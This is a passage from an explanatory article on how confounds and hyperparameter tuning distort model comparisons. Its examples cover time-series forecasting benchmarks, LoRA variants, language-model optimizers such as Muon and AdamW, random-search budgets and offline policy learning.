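| DLinear | 0.195 → 0.193 | 0.196 → 0.199 | 0.648 → 0.609 | 0.285 → 0.246 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 → 0.139 | 0.154 → 0.154 | 0.540 → 0.548 | 0.177 → 0.176 |

The gains are largest on Solar and Traffic, except for Crossformer, which hardly gains on any dataset. The short look-back window may explain this, because the calendar inputs supply some of the information it leaves out. Solar has a reading every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover 16 hours, less than a full day. Traffic has hourly readings, so 96 steps cover four days and don't include the same time last week.

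On Solar, iTransformer with its default inputs beats PatchTST with its own defaults by 0.197 to 0.225. Giving PatchTST the calendar first splits the gain into two parts:

0.225 − 0.197 = (0.225 − 0.196) + (0.196 − 0.197) = 0.029 − 0.001

Calendar inputs account for iTransformer's entire lead over PatchTST. The lead could easily be mistaken for a benefit of iTransformer's attention between channels, which PatchTST lacks. The same calculation would be unreliable on Electricity and Traffic, because PatchTST may have had a longer look-back window there than the stated 96. Its scores on those datasets are close to its later results with a window of 336. Its gain from calendar inputs is still a fair measurement, because Moretti and colleagues kept the other settings fixed.

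Researchers are more likely to make this kind of mistake when they copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the baselines, a practice that Moretti and colleagues say is growing. The copied score reflects the old model's inputs and weight sharing, but the new model has whatever its developers chose. If they gave it calendar inputs and per-channel parameters, the comparison credits the new architecture with the effects of both. Readers can't separate these effects using the published numbers, because nobody ran the baseline with the same extras.

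### What is left for the architecture?

Moretti and colleagues then gave all the neural models calendar inputs and per-channel parameters and tuned each one. The differences between them became small. At horizon 96 on Weather, seven neural models, including a plain multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers), scored between 0.147 and 0.149. On Electricity, the perceptron, TimeMixer and the plain Transformer all scored 0.129, and PatchTST scored 0.125.

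PatchTST had a clearer lead on Traffic, with 0.345 against 0.362 for the plain Transformer. But at horizon 192 the plain Transformer was ahead, 0.374 to 0.384, and at the two longest horizons the models were within 0.003 of each other. Moretti and colleagues chose the hyperparameters at horizon 96 and reused them at the others, so PatchTST's advantage may depend on tuning for each horizon.

In this comparison, patching, PatchTST's method of cutting the window into short segments, worked well across several architectures and made long windows easier to process. This is an observation rather than a controlled result, because all the Transformers compared used some form of patching. A Transformer with pyramidal attention, which processes the series at several time scales, also did well.

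In another experiment, they replaced iTransformer's defining component, its attention between channels, with a plain feedforward layer, so that no information could pass between channels. With a look-back and horizon of 96, the MSE went from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and fell from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic and from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. Across 48 comparisons, covering the four datasets with three look-back lengths and four horizons, the version without attention had the lower error in 35, the original in 10, and they tied in three. The original had the lower error on Electricity at horizon 720 with every look-back, by up to 0.006.

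However, this experiment probably did not test the attention in the paper's strongest iTransformer. According to the appendix, the iTransformer it used had tuned hyperparameters and per-channel parameters, yet it scored 0.148 on Electricity and 0.171 on Weather, worse than the 0.139 and 0.154 of the untuned version with per-channel parameters.

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Moretti and colleagues argue that these overlooked choices can matter more than the layers that process the sequence, and propose a form for developers to declare them. Their results support this for the four datasets, though architecture still seemed to matter on Traffic and Solar, where DLinear stayed well behind the neural networks even after tuning and with the same extras.

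### Does it help to model dependence between channels?

The other channels probably hold useful information. A traffic jam at one sensor often reaches the next one later, and *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026), a survey, gives weather variables and electricity demand in neighbouring regions as further examples. Researchers disagree about whether current models gain from this information, and on which data.

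In *TFB*, a benchmark with 25 multivariate datasets, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared PatchTST with Crossformer on ten datasets at horizon 96. Crossformer overtook PatchTST as the correlation between channels rose. On PEMS-BAY, a set of 325 traffic sensors with the strongest correlation in the benchmark, Crossformer had a mean absolute error of 0.326, compared with 0.361 for PatchTST.

But the rule does not hold throughout their full results. At horizon 720 on PEMS-BAY, PatchTST is ahead of Crossformer, 0.448 to 0.494. The sensors report every five minutes, so 96 steps are eight hours and 720 steps are two and a half days. Current traffic on one road may help a lot in predicting traffic on a neighbouring road this afternoon, but little in predicting it for the day after tomorrow. The two models also differ in more than their use of other channels. Crossformer has per-channel parameters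 and PatchTST does not, which is the confound that Moretti and colleagues measured.

Brigato and colleagues tested the rule with PatchTST and iTransformer on 14 datasets, also at horizon 96. They measured similarity between channels by how much variance a principal component analysis could explain, and found no relationship between this similarity and which model won. This counts against a general rule, but their datasets did not include PEMS-BAY or the other PEMS traffic sets where Crossformer had done well. iTransformer did much better on one dataset, the brain recordings in MotorImagery, with an average MSE of 1.69 against 3.77 for PatchTST. Attention between channels can't be the whole explanation, because TimeXer also uses it and scored 3.65.

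The usual datasets may be poorly suited to showing whether modelling dependence between channels helps. According to *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025), the channels of ETT, Electricity, Weather and Traffic depend on each other so little that these benchmarks favour channel-independent models. The paper adds six chaotic systems whose differential equations link the channels. These systems are a cleaner test of whether a model can use dependence at all, but results on them don't show whether an electricity company's own data contain enough of it to matter.

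A trained model can also rely on other channels even if they don't make it more accurate. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) replaced the histories of all the other channels with histories from a different time. This raised iTransformer's error in all eight settings they tried, by 16% on average. This finding is compatible with the results of removing the attention, because Choi, Park and Cho changed the inputs of a model that had already learned to use them, whereas Moretti and colleagues trained a new model without information from the other channels. The new model could compensate by making better use of each channel's own past.

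The same study also has some evidence of a real benefit from using other channels. When Choi, Park and Cho took a finished channel-independent model and added a small, limited correction based on the other channels, the forecasts improved in 12 of 16 settings. That would be hard to explain if the standard datasets held no useful information across channels.

Some models may fail to use information available in other channels. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on large collections of series and used without further training. In one test the target was an exact copy of another channel, delayed by 8 or 16 steps, so a model with access to that channel's past could have forecast the next 8 steps perfectly. Chronos-2 was much more accurate with the other channel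 than with the target alone, but the other four models, including TimesFM-3, hardly improved. A sparse linear regression fitted to the same window forecast the target almost exactly.

A null result like the one for iTransformer could therefore mean either that the other channels added no useful information or that the attention was bad at extracting it. Repeating the replacement experiment on PEMS-BAY, at both short and long horizons and with the same per-channel parameters in both versions, would help distinguish these explanations.

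## Is a comparison fair if every model gets the same settings?

Giving every model RevIN or calendar inputs removes a confound, because the models no longer differ in whether they have them. Using the same learning rate, batch size and look-back window for every model can make a comparison unfair, though, because the best values differ from model to model. A shared value that suits one model can make another perform worse, and the gap then looks like a difference in quality.

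### Two error curves

Here are the errors of two invented models at four learning rates:

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.480 |
| Model B | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.395 | 0.415 |

Plotted against the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, each row makes a U-shaped curve. Model A has its lowest error at 0.001 and model B at 0.01. Both curves follow the formula

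error = m + k·d²

where m is the model's lowest error, d is the distance from its best learning rate in factors of ten, and k is how steeply the error rises (0.02 for both). If both models use the same rate, the difference between them is

error of B − error of A = (m_B − m_A) + (k_B·d_B² − k_A·d_A²)

The first bracket is the difference between the models at their best, which is −0.005, in B's favour. The second comes entirely from the shared setting. At a rate of 0.001 it is +0.020, so A appears to win by 0.015. At 0.01 it is −0.020, so B appears to win by 0.025, five times its real advantage. A rate halfway between the two optima would favour neither model here, but only because the curves are equally steep.

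The best learning rate differs between models partly because their loss functions differ in curvature. In a model with a single weight w and a loss of ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is 10, a rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step, and any rate above 0.2 makes w grow without bound. If λ is 1, a rate of 0.1 covers only a tenth of the remaining distance per step. Real networks have many weights, and their curvature changes during training, but the most sharply curved direction sets a similar upper limit on the learning rate. A new architecture or a new way of choosing the starting weights can change the curvature and therefore the best learning rate.

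### A look-back of 96 steps

The best-known shared setting in long-term forecasting is a look-back of 96 steps. On the Weather and Solar datasets, this is only 16 hours, so the input never covers a full daily cycle.

Shared settings put DLinear at a disadvantage, as its developers had warned. When Brigato and colleagues tuned it, its MSE on Weather at horizon 96 fell 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. They searched over both the learning rate and look-backs between 96 and 512, so this result alone doesn't show which mattered. But the least-squares linear models of Moretti and colleagues, which have no learning rate, improved from 0.195 with 96 input steps to 0.174 with 336, so the longer input probably accounts for most of DLinear's gain.

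With a look-back of 96 for both models, iTransformer has an error of about 0.170 on this task and DLinear about 0.196. A tuned DLinear at 0.168 would eliminate iTransformer's lead, but comparing it with an untuned iTransformer would be unfair to iTransformer. Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned iTransformer in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* and got an error of 0.156.

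Tuning can also reorder a whole leaderboard. TSLib, a widely used forecasting benchmark, has average errors for its models both with shared settings and after a search for each model. Brigato and colleagues list the top three:

| | Shared settings | Separate search |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 |

The order in the second column is the reverse of the order in the first. The search improved PatchTST by 0.068 and iTransformer by only 0.025. However, the TSLib developers did not document which hyperparameters they searched or which look-backs they used, so we can't be sure that the look-back caused the reversal.

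The results of Abdelmalak and colleagues make it a plausible cause. They chose the look-back for each model, dataset and horizon from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps by validation error, and also tuned the learning rate, model size and dropout. For channel-independent models, such as PatchTST and DLinear, 96 steps was best only 11% of the time, and the best was usually 336 or 720. For models that use other channels, such as iTransformer, 96 or 192 was best in 55% of cases. Fixing the look-back at 96 therefore tends to favour models that use other channels. They suggest that a model without access to other channels needs more of each channel's own past, though they didn't test this separately.

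The same problem can arise between two models that both use other channels. On Weather at horizon 96, Crossformer beat TimeMixer with a look-back of 96 but lost to it with a look-back of 336. The best look-back also depended on the dataset. It was usually around 96 steps on the hourly ETT data and more than 336 steps on the 15-minute ETT data, which are similar lengths of time.

Abdelmalak and colleagues also ranked the tuned models and put PatchTST first, but this ranking is less reliable than their look-back results. PatchTST led on three of the seven standard datasets. For two of those three, Electricity and Traffic, the team copied its scores from the TimeMixer paper instead of running the model. On Traffic, the copied scores for PatchTST and TimeMixer are identical at all four horizons, which looks like a mistake.

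### LoRA and its variants

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on examples of a particular task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by freezing each of the model's weight matrices W and learning a small correction to it:

output = Wx + (α/r)·BAx

A and B are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r is called the rank, and α is a scaling constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 have 65,536 between them.

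Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants. LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values, while PiSSA starts both from the largest components of W. PiSSA's developers reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DoRA learns the size and direction of the weights separately, and its developers reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked whether 64 such papers had tuned the plain LoRA baseline. They counted a learning rate as tuned if the paper tried at least three values. By that standard, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank.

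They then retested nine variants against plain LoRA, trying four learning rates in every factor of ten. They ran all ten methods on two combinations of model and task, and LoRA with four of the variants on most of the others. For mathematics they trained on 100,000 examples and averaged the accuracy on GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. For code they used two standard sets of programming problems. At rank 128, with each method at its best learning rate, the gaps in percentage points were:

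| Model | Task | Learning rates tried | Methods | Gap from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics | 0.000002 to 0.002 | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Mathematics | 0.000011 to 0.0063 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 0.00002 to 0.002 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | Code | 0.00002 to 0.002 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mathematics | 0.00002 to 0.002 | 5 | 1.81 |

On commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B, all ten methods peaked at about 37%.

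Their measurements for Qwen3-0.6B are a real version of the two invented curves, turned upside down because higher accuracy is better:

| Learning rate | 0.000011 | 0.00002 | 0.000063 | 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.07 | 48.37 | 49.27 | 49.60 | 47.08 | 1.27 |
| PiSSA | 48.77 | 49.43 | 48.44 | 43.84 | 34.37 | 17.35 |

Someone who fixed the learning rate at 0.000011 would report that PiSSA beats LoRA by 5.7 points, but at 0.0002 they would report that LoRA wins by 5.8. With each at its own best rate, LoRA scores 49.60 and PiSSA 49.43. Both scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 over three runs, so there is no clear winner. LoRA's accuracy collapses at the right-hand end of the table, where the rate is too high, so real curves can be less regular than the U-shapes above.

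The distortion is larger on Llama-2-7B. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, PiSSA scores 29.84 on mathematics and LoRA 22.69. At their best rates with the same batch size, they score 35.31 and 35.66. The apparent gain splits into the same two parts as before:

29.84 − 22.69 = (35.31 − 35.66) + 7.50 = 7.15

When both methods use a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA beats LoRA by 7.15 points. When each uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA is 0.35 points worse. The shared rate therefore shifts the result by 7.50 points in PiSSA's favor, because it is further below LoRA's best rate than below PiSSA's. The shared batch size also affects the result, because larger batches need higher learning rates. With a batch size of 16 and the same learning rate, PiSSA's lead falls to 4.14 points.

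Curvature explains part of the difference. Lee and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA. PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower, as the one-weight example would predict. Two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, started with up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but their best rates were only 18 times lower. Curvature therefore shows that these variants need lower learning rates than LoRA, but it doesn't reliably predict how much lower, so researchers still have to search for the best rate.

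Plain LoRA did not always match the other methods in these results. On code with Llama-2-7B, it came last of the five, 1.75 points behind a variant called Init[AB] that starts both matrices at random values, although each Llama score comes from a single run. The comparison also varied with rank. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA scored up to 1.67 points below LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, but 0.33 points above it at rank 256. Lee and colleagues took their remaining settings mainly from the PiSSA code. The original experiments with DoRA and MiLoRA, another variant, used a different learning-rate schedule and some dropout, so those methods might improve with a wider search.

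But a separate, broader retest supports the main finding. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks, including image classification. They too found that the learning rate mattered more than other hyperparameters, and that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

### Optimizers for language models

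When researchers compare optimizers, the meaning of "the same learning rate" is doubtful, because the same value can produce steps of different lengths. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size, so its update for a single weight can be close to 1 before it is multiplied by the learning rate. Muon, a newer optimizer, processes the gradients of a weight matrix together and makes the update approximately orthogonal. For a 256 by 256 matrix, the entries of such an update have a typical size of 1/16 before they are multiplied by the learning rate.

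Weight decay has a similar problem. It shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. Two optimizers with the same coefficient but different learning rates therefore shrink the weights by different fractions.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Developers of new optimizers had mostly claimed that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of training text, a common guideline of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

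For the smaller models, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. For larger models, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best values from a fitted formula. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, which improved on the predicted settings by at most 0.003.

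Speedup here compares how much training text two optimizers need to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.4. This measure ignores any extra computing time per step.

Much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the training speed without being any better than tuned AdamW. Compared with the tuned version, the best alternatives were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smaller models, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. One of the most accurate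 claims was a speedup of 1.4 for Soap, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately for their own comparison.

The remaining speedup at 1.2 billion parameters had no visible effect on what the models could do. After training on the largest amount of text, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten language benchmarks, and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%.

Similar optimizers sometimes needed very different settings. The best weight-decay coefficient was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Kron, which transforms gradients with matrices, did best at about 0.5 and needed this high value to beat AdamW. The conventional value is 0.1 because it suits AdamW, so using it for every optimizer would have favored AdamW while appearing neutral.

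Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers could change during training. The loss curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run, so they compared only finished runs. The ranking also depended on how much text the models were trained on. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, Soap also beat Muon on a model of 300 million parameters. The amount of training text is therefore another shared setting that can favour one method.

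#### Why two careful studies disagree about Muon

At about the same time, Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tuned a similar set of optimizers on models of up to 720 million parameters. Both studies found that weight decay helps, that the learning rate should fall to a small value by the end of training, and that some refinements of AdamW outperform it. But Semenov and colleagues found Muon worse than two of those refinements, Mars and AdEMAMix, while Wen and colleagues found it clearly better than Mars.

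Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens in their most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise. Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens for their biggest models, but carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for models of comparable size. They also tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's embedding layer, which improved its results.

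This explanation comes from one side and is based on what that side calls an initial investigation. Nobody has confirmed it by running both sets of optimizers at both batch sizes. If it is right, neither ranking is wrong. Semenov and colleagues' ranking would be more relevant to someone training on a few processors with small batches, and Wen and colleagues' ranking to someone with a large cluster.

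#### What later tests found

In June 2026, some of the same researchers revisited whether Muon's advantage disappears as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) confirmed a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, the speedup rose to between 20% and 30%. The shrinking advantage in the first study may therefore have come partly from how Muon used weight decay, which tuning the coefficient did not fix.

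They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, and its final loss was 0.04 lower with Muon and Hyperball than with AdamW. This is the largest of these comparisons, but they picked the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, so it doesn't show that Muon would keep its lead over a fully tuned AdamW at that size.

A smaller study from October 2026 shows that even when optimizers are tuned separately, the winner can depend on whether they get equal data or equal training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, gave AdamW and Muon the same number of configurations to try on models of 2.7 to 33.6 million parameters. The best learning rate was 0.010 for Muon on every task, and 0.0003 or 0.001 for AdamW. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But its steps took longer, and with equal training time AdamW had the lower average validation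 loss on both language models, by 3% and 7%. Muon still led on the two image tasks, by about 20%.

Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation of Muon on one processor, and they warn against applying their timings to larger models. Wen and colleagues put Muon's overhead per step below 10% with a good implementation. Whether to equalise data or training time depends on which is scarce, and that can't be decided by tuning.

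### When shared settings are reasonable

Using shared settings takes much less compute. Testing ten LoRA methods at 13 learning rates, with three runs each, takes 390 training runs, while testing them at one shared learning rate takes 30. A university group with only enough compute for 30 runs may have to choose between a shared-settings comparison and none at all.

Shared settings are also easier to check. Another group can repeat the experiment from one short list of settings, but to repeat a separate search for every model, it needs a record of what the researchers tried and how they chose. TSLib's ranking based on separate searches is probably fairer, but its documentation doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat those searches exactly.

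The strongest reason for shared settings is that they limit selective tuning, where researchers tune their own method carefully but not the baselines. Lee and colleagues found LoRA papers in which researchers varied the rank for the new method but kept plain LoRA at one rank. Abdelmalak and colleagues describe a 2025 forecasting example in which IRPA's developers tried several look-back lengths for their method but kept the baselines at 96. Requiring a look-back of 96 for every model would have prevented this.

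Giving every model the same settings works only if the people proposing the new model don't choose those settings. Otherwise they can pick the learning rate that makes their method look best and truthfully report that every model used it. A convention like the 96-step look-back removes that freedom, but it still favours some models over others. It also gives developers a reason to design models that do well with 96 steps, even if users have much longer recordings.

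A same-recipe comparison gives the right answer when the task itself fixes the shared value. If a sensor stores only its last 96 readings, DLinear's score with 336 readings is irrelevant. Similarly, a team that can train on only a fixed number of tokens needs to know how the models compare at that number.

Researchers with a limited budget can also share some settings and tune others. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA reached at most 16.1% when Lee and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 and varied only the batch size. It reached about 20.6% when they varied the learning rate instead, whether the batch size was fixed at 16, 64 or 128. This suggests that sharing a batch size does little harm when comparing LoRA methods, as long as each method has its own learning rate. Wen and colleagues found that Muon needed only its learning rate retuned as models grew, while AdamW also needed changes to its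 weight decay, batch size and warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. In forecasting, the look-back and the learning rate are the obvious settings to tune separately for each model.

Researchers who have searched over a hyperparameter can publish each model's results at every value they tried, without any extra computing. Readers can then compare the models at any shared value and at each model's best value. They can also check whether a best value lies at the edge of the range searched, where a wider search might have found a better one.

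## How does the amount of hyperparameter search decide which model wins?

If each model gets its own settings, researchers have to decide how long to search for them. Searching longer never lowers the best validation score found, but some models gain much more from a long search than others. The winner can therefore change with the tuning budget, even when every model gets the same budget.

### The expected best score after n trials

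Random search is the easiest kind to analyse. Researchers draw n configurations at random from the search space (the values they are willing to try), train a model with each, and keep the one with the best validation score. Each training run is one trial. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) worked out the score this procedure reaches on average.

Let V be the validation score of a single random trial, with higher scores better. The best of n trials is no higher than v only if every one of them is no higher than v. The trials are independent, so

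P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)^n

The probability that the best score is exactly v is the difference between P(V ≤ v)^n and P(V < v)^n. Weighting each possible score by its probability gives

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Suppose method A scores 0.80 with every configuration, while method B scores 0.85 in one trial in ten and 0.70 otherwise. All n trials of B miss the good configurations with probability 0.9^n, so B's expected best is

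0.70 · 0.9^n + 0.85 · (1 − 0.9^n) = 0.85 − 0.15 · 0.9^n

| Trials per method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, expected best | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B, expected best | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| Chance that B beats A | 10% | 41% | 65% | 69% | 88% | 99% |

A has the higher expected score up to 10 trials per method, and B does from 11 trials on. A group that ran 5 trials per method would probably recommend A, and a group that ran 50 would almost certainly recommend B, even though each gave both methods the same budget. At 11 trials, the result still depends largely on luck. The search misses B's good configurations 31% of the time, and the researchers would then report that A wins by 0.10.

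Unequal tuning budgets can make one model appear better than an identical one. Suppose both models' errors across random configurations follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of 10 trials is 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 better. Someone who runs 100 trials of their own model and 10 of the baseline should therefore expect to win by about 0.01, which is enough to change the ranking of models in many published tables on long-term forecasting.

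Dodge and colleagues found a real crossover like the one between A and B. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small convolutional network, which had to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets up to about 10 trials, and the network did better after that. After 50 trials, the best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. The formula needs only the distribution of V, which they estimated from each model's 50 scores, so they did not have to repeat the search at every budget.

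Dodge and colleagues also used the method to estimate how much tuning earlier papers had done. On SciTail, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about 2 random trials to match its published accuracy. DGEM, the new model proposed by the dataset's creators, needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the top model changed with the budget. This suggests that the baselines had received too little tuning, but it doesn't prove it, because the original paper did not report its search and they had to choose the search spaces themselves.

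Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average. It treats the n trials as draws with replacement from the recorded scores, so it can count one trial twice and miss the best one. If researchers record ten trials of method B, its true expected best is 0.798, but the estimate averages 0.774. Tang and colleagues proposed averaging the best score over every set of n different trials in the record, which removes the bias. In a simulation built from real document-classification results, with 25 recorded trials, the original estimate wrongly ranked a simple network above an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. The bias is small if the record is much longer than the budget.

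### Where the search looks

B's chance of finding a good configuration depends on the search space. If p is the share of configurations in the space that score 0.85, its expected best is 0.85 − 0.15 · (1 − p)^n, and the number of trials it needs changes a great deal:

| Share of good configurations in the search space | Trials from which B leads |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 40 | 44 |
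| None | Never |

A researcher who knows roughly where B does well can search a narrow space around that region and find a good configuration in a few trials. But if the researcher fixes an important hyperparameter at a bad default, no number of trials will find a good configuration. Knowing that each model got fifty trials is therefore of little use in judging a comparison unless the search ranges are also reported.

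Choi, Shallue and colleagues argued in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that the hyperparameter search space might be the most important reason for the rankings in earlier optimizer studies. Their main example was Adam. An older optimizer, momentum, moves the weights along a running average of past gradients. Adam divides such an average by √v + ε, where v tracks the squared size of the gradient and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. Most people leave ε at 10⁻⁸. But if ε is very large, the divisor hardly varies, and Adam with a suitably larger learning rate behaves like momentum. So if both are perfectly tuned, Adam cannot do worse than momentum.

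Yet a well-known study from 2017 had found Adam worse. Choi and colleagues reproduced that result when they trained VGG, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. They then reversed two rankings from a 2019 benchmark. With only the learning rate tuned, Adam did worse than momentum on an image task, and plain gradient descent was slightly ahead of both on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. When they tuned all the optimizer settings, Adam came first on both tasks, momentum second and plain gradient descent last.

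The best ε in Choi and colleagues' main experiments varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so leaving it at the default was a substantial handicap. But they usually needed a preliminary search for each optimizer to choose ranges for the larger search space, and sometimes had to repeat it. Their final budgets of 10, 50 or 100 trials do not include these preliminary searches. They also chose the first ranges from experience with similar models, as researchers generally do. Unlike a new method, a popular baseline may come with good ranges that other people spent years finding. Nobody has a reliable way to include that effort in a tuning budget.

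Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with two search grids. Adam lost when the grid varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, but it did as well as the other optimizers when the grid also varied ε. They point out that statistical significance doesn't solve this problem, because a significance test can show that the gap between two chosen configurations is larger than the variation between runs, but not which configurations a different grid would have found.

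To make the problem precise, Cooper and colleagues imagined a demon that can run any search the procedure allows within a time limit, delete whatever results it likes, and show the researchers the rest. A procedure is deceptive if the demon could get them to conclude that A beats B and could also get them to conclude the opposite. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest researcher can make the same choices by accident. Cooper and colleagues proved that one version of random search avoids such contradictions within a given time limit. They acknowledge that this guarantee is limited. A search can avoid contradictions and still lead to the wrong conclusion, for example if its ranges exclude the values that one method needs.

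These results are old and come from small models. Later optimizer comparisons, such as those by Wen and colleagues, tuned far more than the learning rate. But the same problem persists in other fields, and in 2026 one group measured it on a much larger scale.

### What 160,000 training runs show

Offline policy learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a recording of someone operating a robot arm. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms for this task. They ran all ten on 57 continuous-action datasets, such as those for simulated robots and mazes, and five of them on 57 Atari games. They planned 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset, and trained 162,864 policies in total, or about 190 per pair, using nearly a million GPU-hours.

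Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms. When Omi and colleagues trained five of them with the original code and its developers' recommended settings, BCQ scored higher than IQL over 49 datasets, but after tuning IQL was ahead. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had often come near the bottom of earlier leaderboards. After tuning, it was near the middle on the continuous tasks, and a version that trains only on the better recordings came first on Atari. Earlier researchers had probably underrated this simple baseline because they had not tuned it enough.

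Omi and colleagues then asked how many trials are needed to reach the same result as the full search. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. This is to be expected when several algorithms score close together, since small gains can change their order even when each is near its own best score. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking came close to its final form within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

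They suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, an eighth to a quarter of the 200 they ran. That is good advice for finding a strong policy, but it is less safe for ranking close competitors on the continuous tasks, where they say further tuning can still change the order. They also judge whether a ranking has settled by comparing it with the result of their full search, which includes the trials from the smaller searches. The ranking after 150 trials must therefore agree fairly well with the ranking after 200, so the curves can't show whether 1,000 trials would change it again.

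Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Someone who tests one arbitrary configuration with ten seeds may therefore get a precise measurement of a bad configuration. But these percentages include many settings that no careful researcher would use. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two sources of variation were about equal. It makes sense to use the first part of a tuning budget to try new configurations, and then to repeat the best ones with several seeds.

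Their results also show that researchers can't rely on tuning the learning rate alone. The learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm on Atari, but on the continuous tasks it was the discount factor (how much later rewards count) for BCQ and the number of hidden units for the Decision Transformer algorithm. The most influential hyperparameter also often changed from one dataset to the next.

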